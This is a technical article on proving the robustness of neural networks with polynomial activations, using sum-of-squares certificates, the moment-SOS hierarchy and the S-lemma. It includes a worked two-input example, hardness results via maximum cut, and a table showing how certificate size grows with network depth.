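# Verifying neural networks with polynomial activations by sum-of-squares and algebraic methods

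## Polynomial networks and the verification problem

A neural network classifier takes a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of an image, and returns a score for each class. It predicts the class with the highest score. The network computes the scores in layers. Each layer forms weighted sums of the numbers it receives and adds a constant to each. Every layer but the last then applies a nonlinear function, the activation, to each sum separately. The usual activation is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, or a smooth variant such as the GELU. If the activation is a polynomial instead, the network uses only additions and multiplications, so each score is a polynomial in the input.

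A change to the input too small for a person to notice can change a classifier's prediction. Robustness verification means proving that, at a given input, no change up to a stated size alters the prediction. For a polynomial network, this claim is an inequality between polynomials, and algebra and optimisation have exact tools for such inequalities.

Alexandr, Duan and Montúfar (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks*, write a feedforward network as a chain of maps. Each layer sends a vector x to Wx + b, where the matrix W holds the layer's weights and the vector b its biases, and the activation acts on every coordinate between layers. The input dimension n is the number of input variables, the activation degree d is the degree of the polynomial at each hidden neuron, and s is the number of hidden layers. Each hidden layer multiplies the degree by d, so the scores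 have composite degree D = dˢ unless the weights cancel the leading terms.

### Kinds of polynomial network

The simplest polynomial activation raises each neuron's sum to a fixed power, such as 2 or 3. *Activation degree thresholds and expressiveness of polynomial neural networks* (Finkel, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025) defines polynomial networks this way, with all biases set to zero. Every score is then homogeneous, meaning all its terms have the same degree D. Multiplying the input by a positive number t multiplies every score by t to the power D, so the predicted class depends only on the direction of the input. Biases remove this restriction by adding terms of lower degree.

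Finkel and colleagues repeat an old objection to polynomial activations, that networks of a fixed degree are not universal approximators. Adding neurons to a layer does not raise the degree, so some continuous functions cannot be approximated at any width. *Polynomial, trigonometric, and tropical activations* (Khalfaoui-Hassani and Kesselheim, 2025) cites results showing that networks of bounded width and unlimited depth are universal approximators with any continuous non-affine activation, including polynomials. A polynomial network therefore gets its flexibility from a high degree, which also makes it hard to verify.

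Other networks learn the activation's coefficients during training. In *Learning Polynomial Activation Functions for Deep Neural Networks*, Zhang, Nie and Tang (2025) write each layer's activation in plain powers of its input (the monomial basis), with separate coefficients for each layer. Khalfaoui-Hassani and Kesselheim use Hermite polynomials. DeepBern-Nets, which Khedr and Shoukry introduced in 2024, use the Bernstein basis, whose members are multiples of (x − l)ᵏ(u − x)ⁿ⁻ᵏ on an interval from l to u. *Exponential Approximation Rates and Parameter Efficiency of Learnable Bernstein Activations* (2026) studies this architecture. Chebyshev polynomials are another option, useful for approximating a known function.

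All of these are ways of writing a polynomial down. *A Systolic Array Architecture for Nonlinear Activation Functions and Softmax Computation* (2026) approximates the activation tanh between −1 and 1 by the cubic 0.98x − 0.22x³, with an error of at most 0.0073. Here is that cubic in each basis:

| Basis | The cubic in that basis |
|---|---|
| Monomial | 0.98x − 0.22x³ |
| Chebyshev (T₁ = x, T₃ = 4x³ − 3x) | 0.815T₁ − 0.055T₃ |
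| Hermite (He₁ = x, He₃ = x³ − 3x) | 0.32He₁ − 0.22He₃ |
| Bernstein on [−1, 1] | coefficients −0.76, −0.547, 0.547, 0.76 (middle two rounded) |

Every row is the same degree-3 function, so a network built on it has the same scores and the same composite degree whichever row its designers store. The choice of basis does affect training and, later, bounding. For example, Hermite polynomials are orthogonal under the normal distribution, which gives Khalfaoui-Hassani and Kesselheim a closed formula for the average squared output of an activation. From this formula they derive starting coefficients that keep signals from growing or fading from layer to layer. A stated Bernstein degree is only an upper bound on the polynomial's actual degree. *BernBRS* (2026) notes that a straight line also has a Bernstein form of degree n, with evenly spaced coefficients.

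Some polynomial networks have no activation at all. Abad Rocamora, Sahin and colleagues (2022), in *Sound and Complete Verification of Polynomial Networks*, work with networks that get their nonlinearity from multiplying vectors of features entry by entry. The first layer computes a vector of weighted sums of the input z. Each later layer computes a fresh vector of weighted sums of the same z, multiplies it entry by entry with the previous layer's result, and adds that previous result back in. After N layers each hidden entry is a product of N factors,

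(w₁·z)(w₂·z + 1)⋯(w_N·z + 1),

and the scores are weighted sums of these products plus a bias. The degree is N, so here a layer adds one to the degree where a stacked activation would multiply it. The design is a compressed way to store a large polynomial. Listing every coefficient of a degree-N polynomial in thousands of pixels is hopeless, while the number of weights in the factored form grows only linearly with N. Networks of this family have done well at face recognition and image generation.

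### Why such networks are built

The most practical reason to use polynomial activations is encrypted inference. Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on data it cannot read. A client encrypts an image, the server runs the network on the encrypted numbers, and only the client can decrypt the scores. *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (Kern, Manino and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard scheme, CKKS (named after Cheon, Kim, Kim and Song), which supports only addition, multiplication and the rotation of arrays. A ReLU compares its input with zero, which is not one of these operations, so designers replace it with a polynomial.

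Low degrees help because the encryption scheme limits the number of sequential multiplications. In *AutoPoly-HE*, Elkhatib, Hasan and colleagues (2026) estimate that an activation of degree d needs ⌈log₂ d⌉ of these, and they search degrees 2 to 6 for the best trade-off between this number and accuracy. For the standard image network ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a ten-class photo dataset, the search selected 0.2339x² + 1.1185x − 0.0533, with a test accuracy of 85.93%.

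Polynomial networks can be almost as accurate as ReLU networks. In *A Training Framework for Optimal and Stable Training of Polynomial Neural Networks*, Al Hossain and Rahman (2025) got 89% on CIFAR-10 with degree 2 and 91% with degrees 4 and 8, against 91% for the ReLU version. On the harder CIFAR-100, the polynomial networks reached 63%, 65% and 66% with degrees 2, 4 and 8, and the ReLU network reached 64%. A polynomial fitted to the ReLU on an interval grows rapidly outside it, so they added a steep penalty for activation inputs that leave the interval and limited the size of the gradients. With only one of these measures, or neither, training often failed, particularly at the higher degrees.

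Elkhatib and colleagues deal with the same problem by clamping each activation input to a learned interval before applying the polynomial. Clamping requires a comparison, which makes the network piecewise polynomial. An algebraic certificate would therefore hold only on inputs that provably never trigger the clamp.

People also use learned activations outside encryption because they can improve performance. Khalfaoui-Hassani and Kesselheim replaced the GELU with a learned cubic in two well-known models. The accuracy of the image classifier ConvNeXt-T on the ImageNet image collection rose from 82.06% to 82.22%. The perplexity of the small language model GPT-2, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token (roughly, the next word), fell from 19.32 to 18.82. These gains are modest, but many people had expected polynomial activations not to train at this scale at all. Neither model is entirely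 polynomial, because both still contain layer normalisation, which divides by a standard deviation, and GPT-2 also still has its softmax.

Attention lets each token in a transformer draw on the others. Its softmax turns raw scores into positive weights that sum to one, using exponentials and a division. *Geometry of Lightning Self-Attention* (Henry, Marchetti and Kohn, 2024) studies attention without the softmax. The output for token i is then the sum over all tokens j of (xⱼᵀAxᵢ)Vxⱼ, where the x's are the token vectors and A and V are weight matrices. Every term multiplies three input entries, so the output is a homogeneous cubic polynomial, as *Algebraic Invariants of Lightning Self-Attention* (Alexandr, Duan and Montúfar, 2026) also shows. The reason for dropping the softmax is speed. The part of the sum that depends on j is the same for every i, so the model can compute it once, and the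 running time grows linearly with the length of the text instead of quadratically. *Rethinking Attention* (2024) replaces the softmax with a scaled power of the raw scores and reports comparable performance. If the power is a whole number p, the output has degree 2p + 1.

### The verification problem

If the network assigns an input x₀ to class c, the margin against a rival class is the score of c minus the rival's score, which is also a polynomial in the input. The prediction is c wherever all the margins are positive. To verify that the prediction stays the same throughout a region around x₀, we can therefore minimise each margin over the region and check that every minimum is positive.

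The region is usually a ball or a box. Alexandr and colleagues use the ball of all points within straight-line distance ε of x₀. Abad Rocamora and colleagues use the box in which each coordinate may change by at most ε, restricted to valid pixel values from 0 to 1. For the same ε, the ball fits inside the box, so a proof for the box covers the ball, but a ball that contains the box needs a radius of up to ε√n. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so √n is about 55.

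A verification method is sound if it never certifies a false claim, and complete if, given enough time, it settles every claim. Abad Rocamora and colleagues word completeness a little differently, as a guarantee that every refutation is correct. A method that finds the exact minimum of each margin is both sound and complete. A method that computes only a lower bound on the minimum is sound, because a positive lower bound proves that the minimum is positive. It is not complete, because when the bound is negative, the true minimum may be positive or negative.

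Testing, by contrast, gives an upper bound on the minimum margin. An adversarial attack searches the region for an input with a negative margin, typically by gradient descent. Finding one disproves robustness, but failing to find one does not prove it, because the margin is generally not convex and the search may have stopped at a local minimum above the global one.

Kern and colleagues measured how misleading a clean test can be when checking a related property, whether activation inputs stay in range. A CKKS network fails when the input to some activation leaves the interval on which its polynomial is accurate, and engineers commonly set those intervals from sampled data. Kern and colleagues did this for a CIFAR-10 network, and no image in a separate test set, CIFAR-10.1, caused an activation input to leave its interval. They then searched over rotations of up to 17 degrees combined with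 slight pixel noise, and found a failing version of 46.7% of the images. Even if the search had found no failures, it would not have proved that the intervals were wide enough.

Verifiers for ordinary networks do not carry over directly to polynomial networks. Abad Rocamora and colleagues point out that most of them exploit the fact that the ReLU is a straight line on either side of zero, and Kern and colleagues judge that many of the leading techniques are not readily applicable to polynomial networks of high degree.

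### A running example

Alexandr and colleagues give a network small enough to work through by hand. It has two inputs, one hidden layer of two neurons that square their sums, and two output scores. The hidden values are

h₁ = (x₁ + 2x₂)² and h₂ = (3x₁ + x₂ + 1)²,

and the scores are

f₁ = 2h₁ + h₂ + 2 and f₂ = h₁ + 2h₂ + 1.

Multiplied out, they become

f₁ = 11x₁² + 14x₁x₂ + 9x₂² + 6x₁ + 2x₂ + 3,
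f₂ = 19x₁² + 16x₁x₂ + 6x₂² + 12x₁ + 4x₂ + 3.

At the input (1, 0) the hidden values are 1 and 16, which makes the scores 20 and 34. The network predicts the second class. The margin of that class over the first is

m = f₂ − f₁ = 8x₁² + 2x₁x₂ − 3x₂² + 6x₁ + 2x₂,

and it equals 14 at (1, 0). In terms of the hidden values it is just h₂ − h₁ − 1. The margin curves upward along x₁ and downward along x₂, so it is not convex, and the curve on which it vanishes, the decision boundary, is a hyperbola.

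Even here, a few tests can mislead. At the four points reached by moving 0.95 from (1, 0) in either direction along each axis, the margins are 0.32, 42.12, 15.09 and 7.49, all positive. At (0.24, −0.57), which is the same distance away, the hidden values are 0.81 and 1.3225, and the margin is about −0.49. This one evaluation disproves robustness for any ball around (1, 0) with a radius above 0.95. For a radius such as 0.5, no number of positive evaluations would settle the question, because a proof has to cover every point in the ball.

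## Sum-of-squares certificates for a network with one hidden layer

The running example left open whether the margin stays positive everywhere within 0.5 of (1, 0). No number of test points can prove that it does, but an algebraic identity can if it rewrites the margin in a form that is plainly positive throughout the ball.

### Sums of squares and Gram matrices

A polynomial is a sum of squares (SOS) if it equals q₁² + … + qₖ² for some real polynomials q₁, …, qₖ. Squares of real numbers are never negative, so an SOS polynomial is never negative. The decomposition makes a good certificate because anyone can check it by multiplying out the squares and comparing coefficients, without trusting the software that found it.

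Finding the squares takes more work. Take x⁴ − x² + 1, a one-variable case of an example that Zhang and colleagues use. The middle term is negative, so the polynomial's sign is not obvious. List the monomials up to half its degree, z = (1, x, x²), and look for a symmetric matrix Q with zᵀQz equal to the polynomial. Each coefficient gives a linear equation in the entries of Q. The x² term can come from x times x or from 1 times x², so the equations leave one number a free, and Q has the rows

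(1, 0, a), (0, −1 − 2a, 0), (a, 0, 1).

Every value of a gives the same polynomial. The polynomial is a sum of squares, and therefore nonnegative, if some value of a makes Q positive semidefinite. This means that wᵀQw is never negative for any vector w, including vectors that are not lists of powers of x. Choosing a = 0 fails because it puts −1 on the diagonal. Any a from −1 to −½ works, and a = −1 gives (1 − x²)² + x².

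A positive semidefinite Q of this kind is a Gram matrix of the polynomial, and a polynomial is SOS exactly when it has one. The search for squares is therefore a semidefinite program: a problem with a linear objective, linear equations on the entries of a matrix, and the requirement that the matrix be positive semidefinite. These problems are convex, and standard solvers handle them in time polynomial in the matrix size. The side of the matrix is the number of monomials in the list. For n variables and degree up to k there are (n + k)!/(n! k!) of them, which is n + 1 when k = 1 and grows quickly with k. (The next section works out what this means for deep networks.)

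Solvers use floating-point arithmetic, so their output satisfies the identity only approximately. If the eigenvalues of the matrix they return are all well above zero, one can usually round its entries to fractions that satisfy the equations exactly, then check the result by hand or with exact arithmetic.

The method has a blind spot, because a polynomial can be nonnegative without being SOS. *Convergence rate for linear minimizer-estimators in the moment-sum-of-squares hierarchy* (2025) gives the famous example, due to Theodore Motzkin:

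M = x⁴y² + x²y⁴ − 3x²y² + 1.

The polynomial M = x⁴y² + x²y⁴ + 1 − 3x²y² is never negative, because the average of x⁴y², x²y⁴ and 1 is at least their geometric mean, x²y². Suppose M were a sum of squares of polynomials q. The coefficient of x⁶ in that sum is the sum of the squares of the x³ coefficients. M has no x⁶ term, so no q contains x³. By the same argument, no q contains x², because M has no x⁴ term, and then no q contains x, because M has no x² term. The same steps rule out y³, y² and y. Each q is therefore a combination of 1, xy, x²y and xy². Only the square of xy can produce x²y², so the coefficient of x²y² in the sum is zero or positive. In M it is −3, so M is not a sum of squares.

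Adding a constant to M does not help, because the argument does not depend on the constant term. An SOS search over the whole plane therefore finds no lower bound for M, although its minimum is 0. Sixth powers of expressions ax + by + c span the 28-dimensional space of polynomials of degree 6 or less in two variables, so a network with one hidden layer of at most 28 neurons and activation t⁶ can have M as its margin.

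Every quadratic polynomial that is nonnegative everywhere has a sum-of-squares certificate. Its only Gram matrix is the matrix of its own coefficients, which is positive semidefinite whenever the polynomial is nonnegative.

### Restricting the claim to a region

The running example's margin contains −3x₂², so it is negative far from the origin and cannot be SOS. That is no obstacle, since robustness concerns only the ball. Write the ball as g(x) ≥ 0, where g = ε² − ‖x − x₀‖², and look for an identity

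f = σ₀ + σ₁g

in which σ₀ and σ₁ are both SOS. Inside the ball g is nonnegative, so f is too. Outside it g is negative, and f may do as it likes. The polynomial σ₁ is the multiplier of the constraint. A region with m constraints gets m multipliers, one for each, and the polynomials with such an identity form what algebraists call the quadratic module of the constraints.

These identities are sound by construction, but it is much less obvious whether every true claim has one. Mihai Putinar proved in 1993 that a polynomial has such an identity if it is strictly positive on the region and the constraints are Archimedean, which means that R − x₁² − … − xₙ² belongs to the quadratic module for some number R. *An Overview of Convergence Rates for Sum of Squares Hierarchies* (2024) describes this condition as an algebraic certificate of compactness and stresses that it is a property of the chosen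 inequalities, not of the region. For example, the inequalities x ≥ ½, y ≥ ½ and xy ≤ 1 describe a bounded region but fail the condition.

Verification regions easily satisfy the Archimedean condition. For a ball centered at x₀, moving the origin to x₀ puts the ball's inequality in the required form. For the box [−1, 1]ⁿ, adding up the constraints 1 − xᵢ² ≥ 0 gives n − x₁² − … − xₙ² ≥ 0. If a description fails the condition, adding the redundant inequality of a ball that contains the region makes the condition hold. *Density, Determinacy, Duality and a Regularized Moment-SOS Hierarchy* (2025) develops a variant of the moment-SOS hierarchy that does not need the condition, which is mainly of interest for unbounded sets and degenerate descriptions.

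An older theorem by Konrad Schmüdgen applies to any compact region, but its identities also allow multipliers on products of constraints. They can therefore contain up to 2ᵐ SOS polynomials, compared with m + 1 in Putinar's form. A box around a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 constraints, so Putinar's form is the practical choice.

Newton and Papachristodoulou (2022) also apply this method to ordinary networks in *Sparse Polynomial Optimisation for Neural Network Verification*. They write the statement "the input is in the region and the output is unsafe" as a system of polynomial equations and inequalities, then search for an algebraic proof that the system has no solution. A ReLU with input x and output φ can be written exactly as φ ≥ 0, φ ≥ x and φ(φ − x) = 0. Because the sigmoid and tanh are not polynomial, Newton and Papachristodoulou enclose each curve between straight lines, which loosens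 the resulting bounds. A polynomial network needs no enclosure, so any looseness in its bounds comes from the limit on the certificate's degree.

### The moment-SOS hierarchy

Putinar's theorem sets no limit on the degrees of σ₀, σ₁, …, but a computation requires one. We therefore choose a relaxation order k, restrict σ₀ and each product σⱼgⱼ to degree at most 2k, and find the largest γ for which f − γ has an identity within that limit. This is a semidefinite program, and its optimal value is a lower bound on the minimum of f over the region. In 2001, Jean Lasserre proposed solving it for successive values of k. The resulting sequence of problems is called the moment-SOS hierarchy, or Lasserre hierarchy.

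The bound never decreases as k increases, and it never exceeds the true minimum. Under the Archimedean condition, the bounds converge to the minimum. A robust input, one whose smallest margin is strictly positive, therefore gets its certificate at some finite order, but the theorem does not specify which. An input that is not robust gets a negative bound at every order, so negative bounds up to a given order do not show whether an input is non-robust or needs a higher order for its certificate.

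Convergence can also be slow for silly reasons. Gilbert Stengle's example, whose relaxation values have been the subject of recent exact computations cited by *Convergence rate of the moment-SOS hierarchy for univariate polynomial optimization* (2026), has a single variable. Minimise 1 − x² over the interval from −1 to 1, but describe the interval by (1 − x²)³ ≥ 0. The minimum is 0, and no order reaches it. Suppose

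1 − x² = σ₀ + σ₁(1 − x²)³.

At x = 1 this forces σ₀ to be zero, and a sum of squares that vanishes at a point has at least a double root there. The right-hand side then has at least a double root at 1, but the left-hand side has only a single root, so the two sides cannot be equal. Stengle proved that certifying 1 − x² + δ, for small positive δ, requires a degree of at least order 1/√δ. The same problem is trivial at order 1 if the constraint is written as 1 − x² ≥ 0.

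However, *Finite Convergence of the Moment-SOS Hierarchy on the Product of Spheres* (2025) restates Jiawang Nie's theorem that the hierarchy reaches the exact minimum at a finite order if three conditions hold at every global minimiser. Roughly, the constraints that hold with equality there must have linearly independent gradients, each of those constraints must have a nonzero multiplier, and the function must curve upward in the remaining directions. Almost all problems meet these conditions, as Zhang and colleagues note, but the order required can still be far too large to compute.

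One can often tell from the dual form of the semidefinite program that the exact order has been reached. The dual replaces each monomial with an unknown number, treated as the average of that monomial over some probability distribution on the region. It then imposes conditions that true averages would satisfy, among them that the matrix of averages of products be positive semidefinite. If the rank of this matrix stops growing as monomials of higher degree are added (the "flat truncation" condition), the numbers are true averages over finitely many points, and those points are minimisers. If the minimum in a verification problem is negative, these minimisers are adversarial examples.

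Zhang and colleagues used the hierarchy to train activation coefficients with the weights fixed. In a small example with two hidden layers, order 1 failed the rank test, while order 2 passed it and recovered the true coefficients. Order 3 solved all their randomly generated instances, which had up to 40 neurons in a layer. The unknowns in verification are the pixels, whereas theirs were the activation coefficients and the error bound, which total seven variables for a network with one quadratic and one cubic layer.

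### One layer of squares over a ball

For one hidden layer with an activation of degree 2, every margin is a quadratic polynomial, and over a ball the first order of the hierarchy is already exact. The reason is the S-lemma, which Vladimir Yakubovich proved in 1971 for use in control theory. Pólik and Terlaky (2007), in *A Survey of the S-Lemma*, state it for two quadratic functions f and g, neither of which needs to be convex. Provided that g is negative somewhere, the following are equivalent:

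- no point x has f(x) < 0 and g(x) ≤ 0;
- some number y ≥ 0 makes f(x) + y·g(x) ≥ 0 for every x.

The second statement immediately implies the first. The proof of the converse starts with functions that have only terms of degree 2, and plots the pair (f(x), g(x)) in the plane for every x. Lloyd Dines had proved that this set of points is convex, even though f and g need not be. If the first statement holds, the set contains no point in the quadrant where f < 0 and g ≤ 0, so a straight line separates the set from the quadrant. The coefficients of the line are multipliers for f and g. Because g is negative at some point, the multiplier of f is not zero, and dividing by it gives y as the multiplier of g. An extra variable, set to 1 at the end, extends the proof to functions with linear and constant terms by making every term degree 2.

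To verify a network, let f be the margin minus a candidate bound γ, and let g be ‖x − x₀‖² − ε². The centre of the ball satisfies g < 0, so the lemma applies. The margin is at least γ throughout the ball exactly when some y ≥ 0 makes

margin − γ − y(ε² − ‖x − x₀‖²)

nonnegative everywhere. This expression is quadratic, so it is nonnegative everywhere exactly when its matrix, of side n + 1, is positive semidefinite. The multiplier, which in general could be a high-degree polynomial, has shrunk to a single number.

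Here is the calculation for the running example, at (1, 0) with radius 0.5. Put u = x₁ − 1 and v = x₂, so that the ball is u² + v² ≤ 0.25. The margin becomes

m = 8u² + 2uv − 3v² + 22u + 4v + 14.

Take 12 as the multiplier and subtract:

m − 12(0.25 − u² − v²) = 20u² + 2uv + 9v² + 22u + 4v + 11.

For the vector (u, v, 1), the matrix of the right-hand side has the rows

(20, 1, 11), (1, 9, 2), (11, 2, 11).

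A symmetric matrix is positive definite if its leading minors, the determinants of the top-left blocks, are all positive. Here they are 20, 20·9 − 1 = 179, and 844. The right-hand side is therefore positive everywhere, so m is positive on the whole ball and the network is robust at (1, 0) for radius 0.5.

Completing squares turns the matrix into an explicit identity:

m = 12(0.25 − u² − v²) + 20(u + v/20 + 11/20)² + (179/20)(v + 29/179)² + 844/179.

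Inside the ball, the first term and the squares are nonnegative, so the margin is at least 844/179, or about 4.71. The multiplier 12 was chosen for convenience, and any multiplier from 4 to 46 proves that the margin is positive. The best multiplier, about 14.53, gives a lower bound of 4.80, which is the true minimum and is attained near (0.52, −0.13).

Had the input not been robust, no multiplier would have worked, and the S-lemma would have turned that failure into a disproof. The method is therefore both sound and complete here. (A later section finds the exact radius at which this example stops being robust.)

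It also takes little computation. Minimising a quadratic over a ball is known as the trust region problem, which Pólik and Terlaky call easily solvable. For a CIFAR-10 image, it requires an eigenvalue decomposition of a 3,072 × 3,072 matrix and then a search over the single number y. The width of the hidden layer affects only the time it takes to form that matrix.

Bartan and Pilanci, in *Neural Spectrahedra and Semidefinite Lifts*, use the same fact about quadratics for training. They use semidefinite programming to find a globally optimal network with one hidden layer of degree-2 activations in polynomial time, provided the regularisation is suitable and the layer is wide enough. They also remark that exact semidefinite relaxations are exceptionally rare, and a small change to the verification problem is enough to make its relaxation inexact.

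### The same network over a box

A box of half-width ε around x₀ consists of n constraints, ε² − (xᵢ − x₀ᵢ)² ≥ 0, one for each input. Each is quadratic, but the S-lemma allows only one constraint. With several, the plotted set lies in a higher dimension and may not be convex, so a separating plane may not exist. In a simple example from Pólik and Terlaky, the inequalities u² ≥ 1, v² ≥ 1, u ≥ 0 and v ≥ 0 imply uv ≥ 1. But this can't be proved using only nonnegative numbers as multipliers, because subtracting nonnegative multiples of u² and v² from uv leaves a quadratic part that is negative whenever u and v have opposite signs.

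For a box, the difficulty is not specific to one method of proof. Any graph (a set of vertices with edges joining some pairs of them) defines a network with one input xᵢ for each vertex i and one hidden neuron for each edge, computing (xᵢ − xⱼ)² for the edge between i and j. The sum S of the hidden values is convex, so over the box [−1, 1]ⁿ it reaches its maximum at a corner, where every input is −1 or 1. A corner splits the vertices into two groups. Each edge within a group contributes 0 to S, and each edge between the groups contributes 4. The maximum of S is therefore four times the maximum cut, which is the largest number of edges between the two groups in any split.

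Richard Karp showed in 1972 that finding the maximum cut is NP-hard. A polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in the class NP, which few computer scientists believe is possible. The cut problem becomes a robustness question if one class has the constant score 4K − 2 and the rival class has the score S. The margin is 4K − 2 at the input 0, and it stays positive on the whole box exactly when no split cuts K or more edges. A verifier that always answered such questions correctly in polynomial time would therefore solve maximum cut in polynomial time.

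The smallest interesting case is a triangle: three inputs, three neurons, and

S = (x₁ − x₂)² + (x₁ − x₃)² + (x₂ − x₃)².

Two of the three vertices are always in the same group, so a split cuts at most two edges and the maximum of S is 8. If the other class has a constant score of 8.5, the margin is always at least 0.5, so the network is robust on the box.

Order 1 of the hierarchy cannot prove it. The best it can do is a bound of 9, from the identity

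9 − S = 3(1 − x₁²) + 3(1 − x₂²) + 3(1 − x₃²) + (x₁ + x₂ + x₃)².

No choice of multipliers gives an order-1 bound below 9. An order-1 certificate uses only the squares and pairwise products of the three inputs, so its bound must also hold when the inputs are replaced by vectors in the plane of length at most 1, and products by dot products. Three unit vectors at 120 degrees to each other have pairwise squared distances of 3, which add up to 9.

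So the bound on the margin is 8.5 − 9 = −0.5, and the input goes uncertified although it is robust. Maleki, Sadig and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations*, describe the same situation for ReLU networks, where they relax an exact quadratic formulation over a box by dropping the one nonconvex condition, that a certain matrix have rank one. A failed certificate there is also inconclusive. (Their formulation has a variable for each neuron, an approach that a later section takes up for polynomial networks.)

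Order 2 does settle the triangle. Write qᵢ for 1 − xᵢ² and e for x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃. Then 8 − S is the sum of

- ½(1 + e)² + ¾(q₁² + q₂² + q₃²) + ¼(q₁ + q₂ + q₃)², and
- q₁(1 + x₁² + ½(x₂ + x₃)²), together with the two matching terms for q₂ and q₃.

The first line is SOS, and each constraint in the second has an SOS multiplier of degree 2. The bound is now exactly 8. The Gram matrix grows from 4 × 4 to 10 × 10, which adds little computation for three inputs.

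Larger graphs can need a higher order. At any fixed order the semidefinite program has polynomial size, so if one order were exact for every graph, maximum cut could be solved in polynomial time and P would equal NP. Without assuming P ≠ NP, Monique Laurent proved that no order below (n + 1)/2 gives the exact maximum for the complete graph on an odd number n of vertices. The triangle is the case n = 3, which needs order 2.

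Michel Goemans and David Williamson showed in the 1990s that the maximum cut is always at least 0.878 times the order-1 bound, so the bound is at most about 14% too high. For the triangle it is 12.5% too high. The claim that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a better ratio long depended on the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to satisfy systems of equations with two variables each. When Bartan and Pilanci wrote, NP-hardness had been proven only for ratios above 16/17. OpenAI's AI proved the conjecture in work released in October 2026. Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* that, for many optimisation problems, the conjecture implies that doing even slightly better than the semidefinite relaxation is NP-hard. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) also lists a direct proof for maximum cut on unweighted graphs that does not use the conjecture. So unless P equals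 NP, no polynomial-time verifier can guarantee, across all graphs, a better ratio between its upper bound on S and the true maximum than order 1 does. A higher order can still give a tighter bound for particular graphs, such as the triangle.

For a network with one hidden layer, exact verification over a ball is tractable when the activation has degree 2, but NP-hard in the worst case when it has degree 3. Yurii Nesterov proved in 2003 that maximising a cubic polynomial over a sphere is NP-hard when every term has degree 3. One layer of cubic activations can compute any such polynomial, since each product xyz is a linear combination of four cubes of sums and differences of x, y and z.

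It is now less certain how intractable the problem is. NP-hardness rules out a polynomial-time algorithm if P and NP differ, but it does not imply that the problem takes exponential time. To conclude that, researchers usually assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the logic problem 3-SAT takes time at least 2ᶜⁿ for some constant c > 0, where n is the number of variables. OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 with an algorithm that is slower than polynomial but faster than every such exponential. Lower bounds derived from the hypothesis have lost their support, but some may still be true, as Lance Fortnow points out in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The NP-hardness results above still hold because they never used the hypothesis.

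The refutation also does not speed up any verifier. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the algorithm's parameters that the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

Worst-case hardness also says little about a particular network and a particular box. Take the running example again, now over the box where u and v each range from −0.5 to 0.5. Use the multiplier 13 for u and 6 for v:

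m − 13(0.25 − u²) − 6(0.25 − v²) = 21u² + 2uv + 3v² + 22u + 4v + 9.25.

The right-hand side is convex and has a minimum of 2.75 at the corner u = v = −0.5. The margin at that corner is also 2.75, so order 1 is exact for this box, as it was for the ball.

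## How composition raises the degree and the size of a certificate

With one hidden layer of squares, the margin is quadratic and its certificate over a ball needs only a matrix of side n + 1. A second layer changes this quickly. Add to the running example a second-layer neuron that squares h₂ − h₁ − 1. Written in the hidden values, its output is a short expression. Written in the input, it is

64x₁⁴ + 32x₁³x₂ − 44x₁²x₂² − 12x₁x₂³ + 9x₂⁴ + 96x₁³ + 56x₁²x₂ − 28x₁x₂² − 12x₂³ + 36x₁² + 24x₁x₂ + 4x₂².

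The certificates described so far work on this expanded form. Its length depends on the degree and the number of inputs.

### How the degree grows

A weighted sum of polynomials of degree e has degree at most e, so only the activation in a layer can raise the degree. Raising a polynomial p to the power d multiplies its degree by exactly d, because the highest-degree part of pᵈ is the d-th power of the highest-degree part of p. The input has degree 1 and the output layer only forms weighted sums, so s hidden layers give the composite degree D = dˢ. If the layers have different activation degrees, D is their product.

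The degree can fall short only if leading terms cancel in a weighted sum. For example, (t + 1)² − (t − 1)² = 4t, so two squaring neurons can pass t through a layer without raising its degree. Such cancellation requires exact equalities between weights, which weights drawn from a continuous distribution satisfy with probability zero.

In the product networks of Abad Rocamora and colleagues, by contrast, each layer adds only one to the degree. Ten layers give degree 10, compared with 1,024 for ten layers of squares. The size of a certificate problem for the expanded form depends only on the degree and the number of inputs, so an eight-layer product network gives a problem of the same size as three layers of squares with the same number of inputs.

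### The size of the certificate

In a certificate for a region, the degree-D margin minus a bound γ equals σ₀ + σ₁g₁ + …, so some term of the sum must have degree at least D. The relaxation order k is half the highest degree allowed, so k must be at least D/2, rounded up if D is odd.

Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a. At order k, the Gram matrix of σ₀ has side C(n + k, n), the monomial count given earlier. The semidefinite program also has C(n + 2k, n) linear equations, as *Non-SOS Positivstellensätze for semi-algebraic sets defined by polynomial matrix inequalities* (2025) sets out, one for each coefficient that must agree on the two sides. At the lowest possible order for even D, these numbers are C(n + D/2, n) and C(n + D, n). For ten inputs and square activations they come to:

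| Hidden layers | Degree D | Side of Gram matrix | Equations | Memory at 8 bytes × equations² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 11 | 66 | 35 kB |
| 2 | 4 | 66 | 1,001 | 8 MB |
| 3 | 8 | 1,001 | 43,758 | 15 GB |
| 4 | 16 | 43,758 | 5,311,735 | 226 TB |
| 5 | 32 | 5,311,735 | 1,471,442,973 | 17 million TB |

Each row's number of equations is the next row's matrix side, because another layer of squares doubles D.

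The last column matters because the standard solvers use interior-point methods, which at every step solve a linear system with one unknown for each equation. The matrix of that system is usually dense. *On the minimum density of monotone subwords* (2024), a combinatorics paper that ran into this limit with the solver CSDP, gives the memory needed for m equations as at least 8m² bytes. It states that about 100,000 equations already require a supercomputer and that millions are impractical on conventional hardware. The claim about 100,000 equations looks pessimistic, since the formula gives 80 GB and large servers have that much. The claim about millions is hard to dispute, since 5.3 million equations would need about 226 TB.

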